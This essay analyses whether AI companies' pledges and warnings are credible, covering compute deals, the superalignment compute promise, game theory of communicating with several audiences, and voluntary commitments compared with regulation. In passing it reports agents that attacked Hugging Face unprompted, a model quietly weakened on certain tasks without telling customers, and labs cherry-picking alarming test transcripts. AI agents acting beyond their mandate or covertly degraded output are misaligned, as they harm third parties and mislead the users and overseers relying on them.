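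But OpenAI did sign contracts with separate suppliers. The largest was a July 2025 agreement with Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts, worth more than $300 billion over five years. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts, and gave 2029 as the original deadline. By then, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), Stargate had become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans.

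Whether OpenAI abandoned Stargate therefore depends on whether Stargate means the joint company or the capacity target. The company apparently never became active, while OpenAI reached the target early, at least on paper. A company that was bluffing would be unlikely to have signed contracts on this scale, so the record fits a sincere plan that changed much better than a bluff.

Some of the capacity OpenAI has secured is not yet built. The main site, in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about 1.2 gigawatts during 2026. A site in New Mexico was still under construction in September, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects its capacity as far ahead as the end of 2028. Suppliers with signed contracts may also not be paid in full. *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*, a German market report that draws on The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at about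 $750 billion through the end of the decade. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter.

In early 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped one part of the plan, the expansion of Abilene to about 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg attributed the decision to financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms*. OpenAI's Sachin Katti, quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, said the company had chosen to put the capacity in other locations, though the two explanations could both be true.

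Abilene is also one of the few cases where a rival's response is visible. The site's developer, Crusoe, looked for another tenant. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips involved, reportedly gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta, a competitor of OpenAI. Meta had not confirmed any deal at the time. If the report is right, Meta saw an opportunity rather than a warning about demand, as carmakers did when a rival's workers went on strike.

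SoftBank's retreat was more expensive, losing it $3.7 billion when it canceled orders for gas turbines that could generate more than 13 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. Few companies would lose that much on a bluff, so SoftBank probably expected to need the turbines, or at least to profit from a shortage of them. Turbines are scarce and take years to deliver, so the orders may have delayed other builders, whether or not they believed SoftBank's announcements.

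### Nvidia's letter of intent

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, which sets out a deal the parties hope to make, for at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was planned for the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025).

The letter never became a contract. Kumar reports in *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* that Nvidia was to pay in ten installments of $10 billion. By January 2026 the plan was on hold, and in February the Financial Times reported that Nvidia would instead buy up to $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, whether or not OpenAI built the data centers. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) confirmed the smaller stake in June, when OpenAI was also expected to be an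 early customer for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Nvidia may have been bluffing, since the letter was easy to sign and the company would have owed nothing until the first gigawatt was running. But investors had become more cautious, and American technology shares had fallen 17% since the start of the year. Sincere firms also cut back in a slump, so the abandonment is weak evidence about what Nvidia had intended. A bluffing firm would also be unlikely to pay $30 billion when it abandoned its plan.

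The announcement did not deter Nvidia's main competitor, AMD, which agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with up to 6 gigawatts of capacity and gave it the right to acquire 160 million AMD shares. The deal came only weeks after the letter, so AMD and OpenAI may well have been talking already. OpenAI had its own reasons to want a second supplier.

Nvidia's next promise also shrank, but this one ended in a signed agreement. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of financing for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI would lease. Nvidia's shares fell 5%. Three weeks later the proposal had shrunk to less than $120 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, attributes the cut to the investors' reaction. On August 17 Nvidia signed an agreement with a limit of $105 billion. OpenAI's own agreement is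 for up to roughly 8 gigawatts at the site, and the first 0.8 gigawatts should be ready by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project With as Much* (2026).

The signed guarantee is narrower than the headline figure suggests. It covers the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports, from documents filed with the American securities regulator, that the guarantee for each of the nine buildings takes effect only when that building is complete. Nvidia expects the first to take effect no earlier than the end of January 2028. Even then, Nvidia would pay only if the tenant defaulted and several further steps failed to fix the problem. By November 17, 2026, it had paid nothing under the guarantees. The closest it had come to a sunk cost in the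 deal was an advance payment of $1.5 billion for shares in SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the site.

A signed contract can also end without anyone breaking it. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $45 billion for space at a West Virginia campus that the British company Nscale was developing. The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal* explains that Nscale had not yet raised the money to build the campus, and that Anthropic can withdraw if the financing isn't in place by a set deadline. For a rival predicting how much computing power Anthropic will have, whether Nscale meets that deadline matters more than the size of the deal.

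None of this shows whether Stargate made other companies build more or less. They were building at the same time, but they saw the same growing demand for AI and would have built anyway. Doyle and Snyder could separate these explanations because they had decades of monthly plans, revisions and strikes. The AI industry has produced only a few announcements of this size, and a project that a rival quietly dropped because of Stargate would be even harder to find.

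### The promise of 20% for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, its word for making sure that AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the 20% of compute OpenAI had pledged to it, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

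OpenAI didn't formally withdraw the promise. In August 2024 Sam Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as the promise it had made the year before. But the original promise was for one research problem, while "safety efforts" could include a lot of work that a company has to do anyway before it can sell a product. Altman also gave no figures that an outsider could check. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time left.

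Under the original wording, the promise also covered a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power every year. The 20% applied to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and Kumar reports that its access to computing power has roughly tripled annually. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would be about 7% of the total a year later and less than 1% by the summer of 2026. It is also unclear whether the team was to have the full fifth throughout the four years or a fifth in total, spread over them. Under the second reading, its share would have been even smaller.

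This makes it harder to blame the failure on circumstances alone. Demand for ChatGPT had made chips scarce, and a sincere company might have fallen behind for a while, but it would probably have delivered part of what it had promised and explained the delay. If Fortune's sources were right, the shortfall began early, when the promise was hardest to keep. However, the sources were mostly on one side of an internal dispute and may not have known what the rest of the company needed.

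It may also be a mistake to ask whether OpenAI as a whole was sincere, because its leaders had different priorities. Leike and Sutskever surely wanted the chips, while other managers had products that needed them. Sutskever was also one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, and he lost his board seat when Altman returned. The people who cared most about the promise then had less power to enforce it. This resembles the type-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe for governments. Similarly, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's intentions or its circumstances had changed when it later dropped its commitment to pause.

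Rivals responded most visibly by hiring. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning and continued his alignment work there, and Sutskever co-founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. Both moves followed the breakdown at OpenAI, but neither shows that a rival had believed the promise or changed its own pace because of it. Rivals had little reason to do either, because they couldn't see how OpenAI allocated its chips, and even if the team had received its full share, OpenAI would have kept the other 80% for everything else.

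## Statements heard by several audiences at once

Rivals, officials, customers, investors and researchers deciding whether to join the new team could all read OpenAI's promise of computing power. Because a public statement reaches every audience in the same words, it may reassure one and alarm another.

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay. In a passage quoted by Berkowitz, he told American readers that the slowdown should go no further than the US lead over China allowed, but Chinese readers could see the passage too. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to a response quoted in Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge.

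A company can also talk to each audience in private, but people share what they hear. If it wants to sell shares to the public, it has to make much of its case in documents that anyone can read.

### What a second listener changes

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a speaker will be honest with two listeners at once. The speaker knows which of two things is true. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the truth. Sending a message does not itself change the speaker's payoff, which is the sum of what it gets from each listener.

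Suppose a lab's new model is either strong or weak. A customer who misjudges its strength will misuse the model or fail to buy it, which lowers the lab's payoff by 2. A rival is deciding whether to compete. Whether the model is strong or weak, the lab wants the rival to believe it is strong, because that might discourage the rival from competing. This belief adds *g* to the lab's payoff.

In private, the customer can trust what the lab says, but the rival can't. In public, a lab with a strong model has every reason to say so, but a lab with a weak one has to weigh the rival's reaction against the customer's. If *g* is 1, a weak lab that claims to be strong gains 1 from the rival and loses 2 with the customer, so it admits that its model is weak. The rival can then believe a public statement that it would have ignored in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. If *g*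 is 3, the lie gains more than it loses, so every lab claims to be strong. The customer, who could have trusted a private statement, then learns nothing from the public one, a result called subversion.

In general, let *v* be what the lab gains when the customer believes the truth rather than the opposite, and let *w* be the same for the rival. Either may be negative. An honest public statement is possible if

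*v* + *w* ≥ 0

both when the model is strong and when it is weak. It follows that a lab that would be honest with each listener alone will also be honest with both together. (This needn't hold when there are more than two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found cases with three in which private talk is informative and public talk isn't.)

A public statement can be credible even when neither audience would believe it in private. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. In private, it would overstate profits to the raters and understate them to the union, but in public these incentives can offset each other. A lab may likewise want investors to think its model is strong, but fear that rivals will speed up if they think so too.

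| The model is really | Gain from investors if all believe it is strong | Loss from rivals if all believe it is strong | Best public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 | 3 | "Strong" |
| Weak | 2 | 3 | "Weak" |

The claim is honest here, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. It depends on the weak lab gaining less from investors' mistake, perhaps because investors would soon discover it. If the gain were 5 in both rows, both labs would claim to be strong and nobody would learn anything. Opposite temptations therefore keep a lab honest only if the balance between them depends on whether the lab is strong or weak.

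Sometimes a speaker does best by saying nothing. In another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a boss knows which of two employees will be promoted. Each will stay as long as they think they have a fair chance, so the boss keeps both by not revealing the choice. A lab could similarly gain from being vague about its next model, if investors are hopeful enough to buy shares and rivals are doubtful enough not to speed up their own work.

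Some experimental evidence supports the theory. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that senders conveyed more information in games with an honest equilibrium, and that adding a second audience changed how they communicated with the first.

### Strong to investors, weak to rivals

Investors and rivals also watch what a company does. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a company that knows its own prospects and has to raise money on terms that a competitor can see. The competitor might infer something about the company from how good the terms are for investors, and its response then changes the profits that investors are paying for.

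In an invented example, a company needs to raise 3 by selling shares. Its prospects are equally likely to be good or bad, and its profits before investors take their part are as follows.

| Prospects | Rival stays out | Rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 6 |
| Bad | 4 | 1 |

The rival enters if it knows that the company's prospects are good and stays out if it knows that they are bad. Suppose it also stays out if it can't tell. If both types of company sell shares on the same terms, the average profit is 7, so investors ask for three sevenths of the company. The owners keep 5.7 if the prospects are good and 2.3 if they are bad. If the rival could tell the types apart from their terms, the good company would face competition and its owners would keep only 3, while the bad company's owners would keep 1. Both types therefore prefer to offer the same terms. The good company sells its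 shares for less than they are worth, but it loses less this way than it would from competition.

Now suppose that a rival would enter if it couldn't tell which type it faced. If both types offered the same terms, the owners would get less than 1 in either case, so both types prefer terms that reveal which type they are.

Gertner and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the reasonable equilibria are those that maximize the company's expected profit before paying investors, calculated before it learns its own prospects. Often all of these equilibria are pooling, meaning the company acts the same way whatever its prospects, so neither investors nor rivals learn anything. A lab may therefore have an excellent unreleased model even if it doesn't boast about it before a share sale.

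### Two claims, five audiences

An AI company that describes its models as powerful or dangerous has more than two listeners to consider.

| Audience | What the company may gain or lose from "our models are very powerful" | What it may gain or lose from "our models are dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A higher share price | A higher price if danger implies power, a lower one if it implies lawsuits and delays |
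| Customers | More sales | Sales of defensive tools, but also worries about faults and about losing access |
| Rivals | Less competition if they give up, more if they speed up | Less pressure if they slow down |
| Regulators | Government contracts, or unwanted attention | Rules that burden competitors more, or a crackdown on the company itself |
| Staff | Recruits who want to build the best models | Recruits who want to make models safe, but also resignations |

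A warning about an AI model can also be a capability claim, as the Mythos announcement was, and so partly a boast. By contrast, a carmaker that admits its brakes are failing will lose sales, so people tend to believe it. Investors would normally punish a company that exaggerated the dangers of its own product. In AI they may reward it, which leaves customers and the threat of a crackdown to discourage exaggeration.

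### Why rivals discount warnings

A lab that warns of danger would usually like its rivals to slow down whether or not the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines how this incentive affects warnings. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

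Even moderate suspicion can make a warning much less informative. Suppose Lab B thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious danger is close, and knows that Lab A would always warn of a real one. If B thinks A would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there is no danger, a warning raises B's estimate to 71%. If B thinks the false alarm rate is 50%, a warning raises the estimate only to 33%.

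The paper's first result is that labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay as it is after conditions change). Each lab waits for too high a level of risk before acting, because it fears losing its place in the race. As an illustration, suppose a safety project costs each of two labs 2 and prevents a disaster that would cost that lab 10. If both labs do the project, it is worthwhile for each at any risk above 20%. But a lab that does it alone also loses its place, which is worth 4, so it waits until the risk reaches 60%. At a risk of 40%, each lab would act if it expected the other to, but neither will act alone. Better evidence about the risk doesn't help, because neither will act alone even if both are certain that the risk is 40%.

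The second result concerns labs that show only part of their evidence to make a warning sound more severe. Suppose a lab runs 100 tests, and even a harmless model would do something alarming in three of them. The lab can then always produce three alarming transcripts, so a rival that sees only those three learns very little. An honest lab that picks out its worst cases for emphasis weakens its own warning in the same way. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself.

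*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes some people's expectation that a small disaster, which everyone would see, would bring the labs together. In its model of a race where the winner takes nearly everything, such a "warning shot" makes developers think the danger is greater but hardly changes the pressure to deploy first. The race may even speed up if each developer rates its own chances above its rival's, presumably because a lab that trusts itself more than its rival now has another reason to get there first. In the model, the disaster helps only if it is bad enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

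### Rivals agree and outsiders doubt

The reception of Amodei's (2026) essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, seems to contradict these models. The essay gave two reasons for alarm: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had all said they agreed.

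However, Amodei's rivals were unusually well placed to judge his warning. The agents in the main incident belonged to one of them, and he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Agreeing publicly also took little effort. In the early-warning model, a warning succeeds when the labs pay for safety projects, not when they post messages of support.

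Outsiders were in a weaker position. "I don't see what you see in the lab," David Sacks wrote in the post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Sacks had earlier attacked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in October 2025, for a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

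In September 2026, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. He also called them a duopoly and accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so they could form a cartel, an approval process that would override product liability, and evaluators with ties to Anthropic who would police smaller competitors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different political direction. Karpf wants tougher enforcement and believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing they would have the government require of every company. For example, if a rule makes every company spend 100 on tests, a company that already spends 90 pays only 10 more.

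If the charge is right, Anthropic gains from alarming regulators whether or not its models are dangerous. The warning by itself should then not change regulators' beliefs because, as Baliga and Morris argued, every type of speaker would want the same response. The warning would not be evidence of safety either, so the models could still be dangerous.

### Replies to the charge

One reply is that Amodei has been giving this warning for years. Alberto points out that he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. This makes it unlikely that he invented the warning for Anthropic's share offering, though it doesn't rule out a long-term commercial strategy. Albergotti, drawing on long experience of corporate spin, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one reporter's impression, but some critics share it. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety,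 accepted that Anthropic's staff are worried but still called the company hypocritical, because treating safety as a problem it can solve makes building AI look acceptable.

In the same post, quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks said that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted reliability anyway. He meant this to show that the companies' motives weren't purely altruistic. But if he is right about liability, people should be more willing to believe that the companies will slow down, at least as far as their own interests require.

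A lab's refusal to slow down unilaterally also doesn't prove that it was bluffing, since a sincere lab with *t* = 3 races too if it expects its rival to race. Sacks would answer that two companies can simply agree to slow down. The companies say that antitrust law prevents this, which he regards as an excuse.

### The share offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay, so some readers took it for marketing. Karpf instead concluded from the timing that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale.

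The warning could also have hurt the offering. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* described speculation that Anthropic would have to amend its filing with the securities regulator, and that its bankers might accept a lower valuation. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had helped lead Anthropic's latest funding round, was unconcerned and wrote that "the market knows how to price risk". If investors already had the danger in mind, the essay may have done little to raise or lower the price.

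Some warnings to investors have a legal purpose. John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia, said that disclosing risks would limit Anthropic's liability for fraud if disaster struck. A company therefore has reason to list dangers in its filing even if it thinks they are unlikely, so the list is poor evidence that the company is worried about them.

OpenAI probably gave up little when Altman said that it would not go public in 2026, because the company had already let it be known that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Even so, he appeared to be making a sacrifice for safety.

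Critics accused Anthropic of telling different audiences different things. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company's leaders warned the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that the company's filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

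The two descriptions are consistent, since the same ability can make a company money and endanger everyone. Tegmark was wrong to suggest that the boast was entirely private, because the public could by then read it in the filing. But readers of the essay learn mainly why self-improvement should slow down, while readers of that passage in the filing learn why it is worth paying for.

### What customers heard

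Customers worried more narrowly about whether they would get the models they had planned for. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of slowing down had worried some startups that build on these models.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it quietly reduced the model's performance on tasks related to building AI software and hardware, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. After complaints, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. Anthropic's stated purpose was to stop foreign adversaries and rival labs from using the model to improve their own technology, but developers suspected that it wanted to keep the best technology for its own products, some of which competed with theirs. A month later, Mint's *A backlash against Anthropic is brewing in Silicon Valley* described founders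 and software executives who had begun turning to cheaper models after Anthropic released competing tools.

So warnings and restrictions do cost a company business, as the table of audiences suggests. But the customers were reacting to several things at once, and none of these reports shows how much business Anthropic lost because of its safety statements. If it lost little, the risk of losing customers does little to deter false warnings.

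### Telling sincere warnings from self-serving ones

A company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes, so a profit motive doesn't show whether the warning is sincere. More useful evidence comes from situations in which a worried company and an opportunistic one would act differently.

One such situation is a proposed law that would burden the company more than its competitors. An opportunistic company would support regulation in general but oppose that law. Mint reports an allegation by the Center for AI Safety that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If true, this is some evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, but a sincere company might also object to a badly written bill. The amendments Anthropic asked for would reveal more about its motives than its opposition does.

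The scope of a restriction can also indicate the motive behind it. Anthropic's stated reason is plausible if the company limits only work that would help someone build a rival frontier model, but the developers' suspicion is the better explanation if it also blocks ordinary features of apps that compete with its own.

A claim is also more credible when people with different interests make it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, gave much the same diagnosis days before Amodei did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) found that the two agreed point by point about the danger and differed only over the remedy. Someone who has just quit in protest has little reason to promote the company, so this is fairly good evidence that the alarm inside Anthropic was real, but weaker evidence that it was justified.

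Complete evidence should count for more than striking examples, especially when it includes the company's own failures. Amodei's admission that Anthropic had had similar incidents counts only modestly in his favor, because the company had already published an account of them.

A company's warning is tested most when the company has to act on it while losing customers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released nine days before Amodei's essay, soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* reported that Anthropic was considering a new model in response and evaluating its safety as part of the decision. A release alone wouldn't show that the essay was insincere, because Amodei had asked all the labs to slow down together.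 Anthropic's decision would be much stronger evidence if the safety tests went badly and the company had to choose between releasing the model anyway and delaying it at the risk of losing more customers to OpenAI.

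## How regulators respond to voluntary pledges

When a company promises to test its models carefully, a regulator can accept the promise or, unlike rivals and investors, make a rule that requires the tests. Rules take time, expertise and political support, so officials may settle for a promise that delivers most of what a rule would. Companies know this, which gives them a reason to make promises.

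### Promising just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can pre-empt regulation by voluntarily cutting pollution. In the model, consumers want cleaner factories but have to bear the cost of organizing and lobbying for a rule. Firms move first. If they cut pollution enough, a rule would add too little to be worth the lobbying, so consumers don't pursue one. Under some conditions, pre-emption leaves some people better off than regulation would and nobody worse off.

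Suppose an AI safety rule would give the public protection worth 8 and cost 3 to enact, for a net gain of 5. Each unit of protection costs the companies 1. If they voluntarily provide protection worth 5, the public does as well as it would with the rule, so the regulator has no reason to enact it. The companies spend 5 instead of 8.

The firms in Maxwell and colleagues' model cut their pollution, whereas a company that makes a pledge has only said it will act. If the regulator expects companies to keep such a pledge half the time, a pledge of 5 is worth only 2.5 to the regulator, and companies would have to promise 10 to match the rule. A company that meant to keep its word would prefer the rule, which costs it 8, to keeping a pledge of 10. Only a company that meant to break its word would promise 10, so the regulator should trust the larger pledge even less, and the pledge would not forestall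 the rule.

More generally, if the regulator thinks the chance of a pledge being kept is *q*, the companies have to promise at least 5/*q*, and an honest company will promise at most 8. Pre-emption therefore requires *q* to be at least 5/8, or 62.5%. For a rule that brings the public *R* and costs *K* to enact, the condition is

*q* ≥ 1 − *K*/*R*.

Pledges are therefore most effective at forestalling rules that are hard to enact. If enacting the rule subtracted 7 from its benefit instead of 3, the net gain would be only 1, and an honest company's pledge could forestall the rule even if the regulator saw just a 12.5% chance that the company would keep it.

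The threat of a later rule can also give companies a reason to keep a pledge. Suppose keeping the pledge costs them 5, the rule would cost them 8 over the full period, and the regulator responds to a breach by enacting the rule for the rest of the period. If the regulator discovers the breach a quarter of the way through, the rule costs the companies 6, which is more than keeping the pledge would have cost. If discovery takes until halfway through, the rule costs them only 4, so they are better off breaking the pledge. The threat works if the regulator can discover a breach within the first three eighths of the period.

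The threat to regulate also has to be worth carrying out. With an enactment cost of 7, the regulator would no longer find the rule worth enacting after an eighth of the period had passed. Political gridlock therefore makes a weak pledge enough to prevent the rule and removes a reason to keep the pledge.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offers another explanation for agreements that a government sponsors by giving companies modest help and good publicity. Governments may use these agreements as weak tools when political opposition has already made stronger ones infeasible. In that case, the pledge doesn't block a rule, because the opposition already has. To an outside observer, this looks the same as successful pre-emption, since both result in a pledge and no rule.

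Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms released fewer toxic chemicals where membership in conservation groups had grown. They took that growth as a sign that regulation was more likely. So companies seem to respond to the threat of regulation, at least when outsiders can measure what they do.

### The chemical industry's promise

The American chemical industry made such a promise in October 1989, when it created the Responsible Care program. A disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

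In the best-known test of the program, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox point out that the codes specified what firms should do but not how much they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required ongoing reductions, but a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Firms assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish each other.

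King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic emissions that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, to see whether each firm was getting cleaner or dirtier relative to similar firms.

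Large firms, well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox found no sign with either method that the program had helped.

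The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. An official who looked only at that total might have called the program a success and missed that members were improving no faster than before it began, while non-members had sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to firms outside it.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. It used the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once, so conditions at a firm's plant in New Jersey may influence whether its plant in Louisiana is in the program without directly affecting pollution there. The study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the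 analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7–9% higher than that of comparable plants, which would cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress.

If the chemical industry hoped its voluntary program would prevent regulation, it succeeded only partly at best. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require many chemical plants to match the pollution controls of the cleanest plants of their kind. The program may have prevented other rules, but there would be no record of rules that nobody proposed.

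The nuclear industry's equivalent seems to have worked better. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain the whole difference. But King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by informed outsiders.

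### Penalties for everyone, or only for those who promised

A regulator could penalize every AI developer that skips safety precautions, or only those that had promised to take them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares these two policies.

In the model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. In the main example, a reckless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy the strategies that have earned others the most, so those strategies spread.

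Ignoring small earnings along the way, and in convenient units, two careful developers earn 0.5 each. If the risk of disaster is *r*, two reckless developers earn 0.75(1 − *r*) each. A reckless developer facing a careful one earns 1.5(1 − *r*), and the careful one earns nothing. At a risk of 60%, two reckless developers earn 0.3 each and a lone reckless developer earns 0.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the small game with *t* = 5. At 75%, a lone reckless developer earns only 0.375, and the game becomes a stag hunt, as with *t* = 3.

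Han and colleagues' formulas divide the risks into three ranges.

| Risk of disaster | Best for the developers as a group | Penalties for all reckless developers | Penalties only for broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Being reckless | Can make developers too careful | Developers decline to promise and stay reckless |
| 33% to 78% | Being careful | Often fail if they are costly to impose | Usually make more developers careful |
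| Above 78% | Being careful | Hardly needed | Hardly needed |

In this model, the pledge is an agreement that takes effect only if both developers accept it. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy is to offer the agreement, be careful if the other developer accepts, be reckless if it refuses, and punish it if it accepts and then cheats. At a risk of 60%, a developer that refuses the agreement ends up in a reckless race and earns 0.3, while one that accepts and keeps it earns 0.5. At low risk, recklessness pays better, so developers refuse the agreement and face no penalty. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know how large the risk is, which is an advantage with a new technology.

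Punishment slows the cheater, but it also slows the honest developer that imposes it. In one example, the cheater's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest developer's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer is now faster. If punishing lowers the honest developer's speed by a full unit, the developer stops, and some cheaters survive. When an outside institution imposes the penalty instead, the honest developer loses no speed, and the results are similar.

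At a 60% risk of disaster, Han and colleagues found fewer reckless developers with agreements than with general penalties for most strengths of punishment, but apparently not all. The case for agreements is clearest at low risk, where general penalties discourage risks that are worth taking if only the developers' own earnings count. If a disaster also cost outsiders as much as two careful developers earn between them, recklessness would be worthwhile only at risks below 20%, instead of 33%. Most victims of an AI disaster would probably be outsiders, so letting a developer avoid penalties by declining to promise is more dangerous than it is in the model.

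These results don't support pledges that nobody enforces. Without the penalty, a developer at 60% risk would earn 0.6 by promising and then cheating a careful partner, instead of 0.5 by keeping its word. Cheating would spread, and the partner could learn nothing from a promise. The penalty also works only if someone notices the cheating, which happens automatically in the model. Responsible Care had neither outside checks nor, in practice, penalties.

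### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. These were the first major pledges that AI companies made to a government. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to develop ways to label AI-generated sound and images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The document set no penalties for breaking the commitments, which the companies said they intended to keep until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

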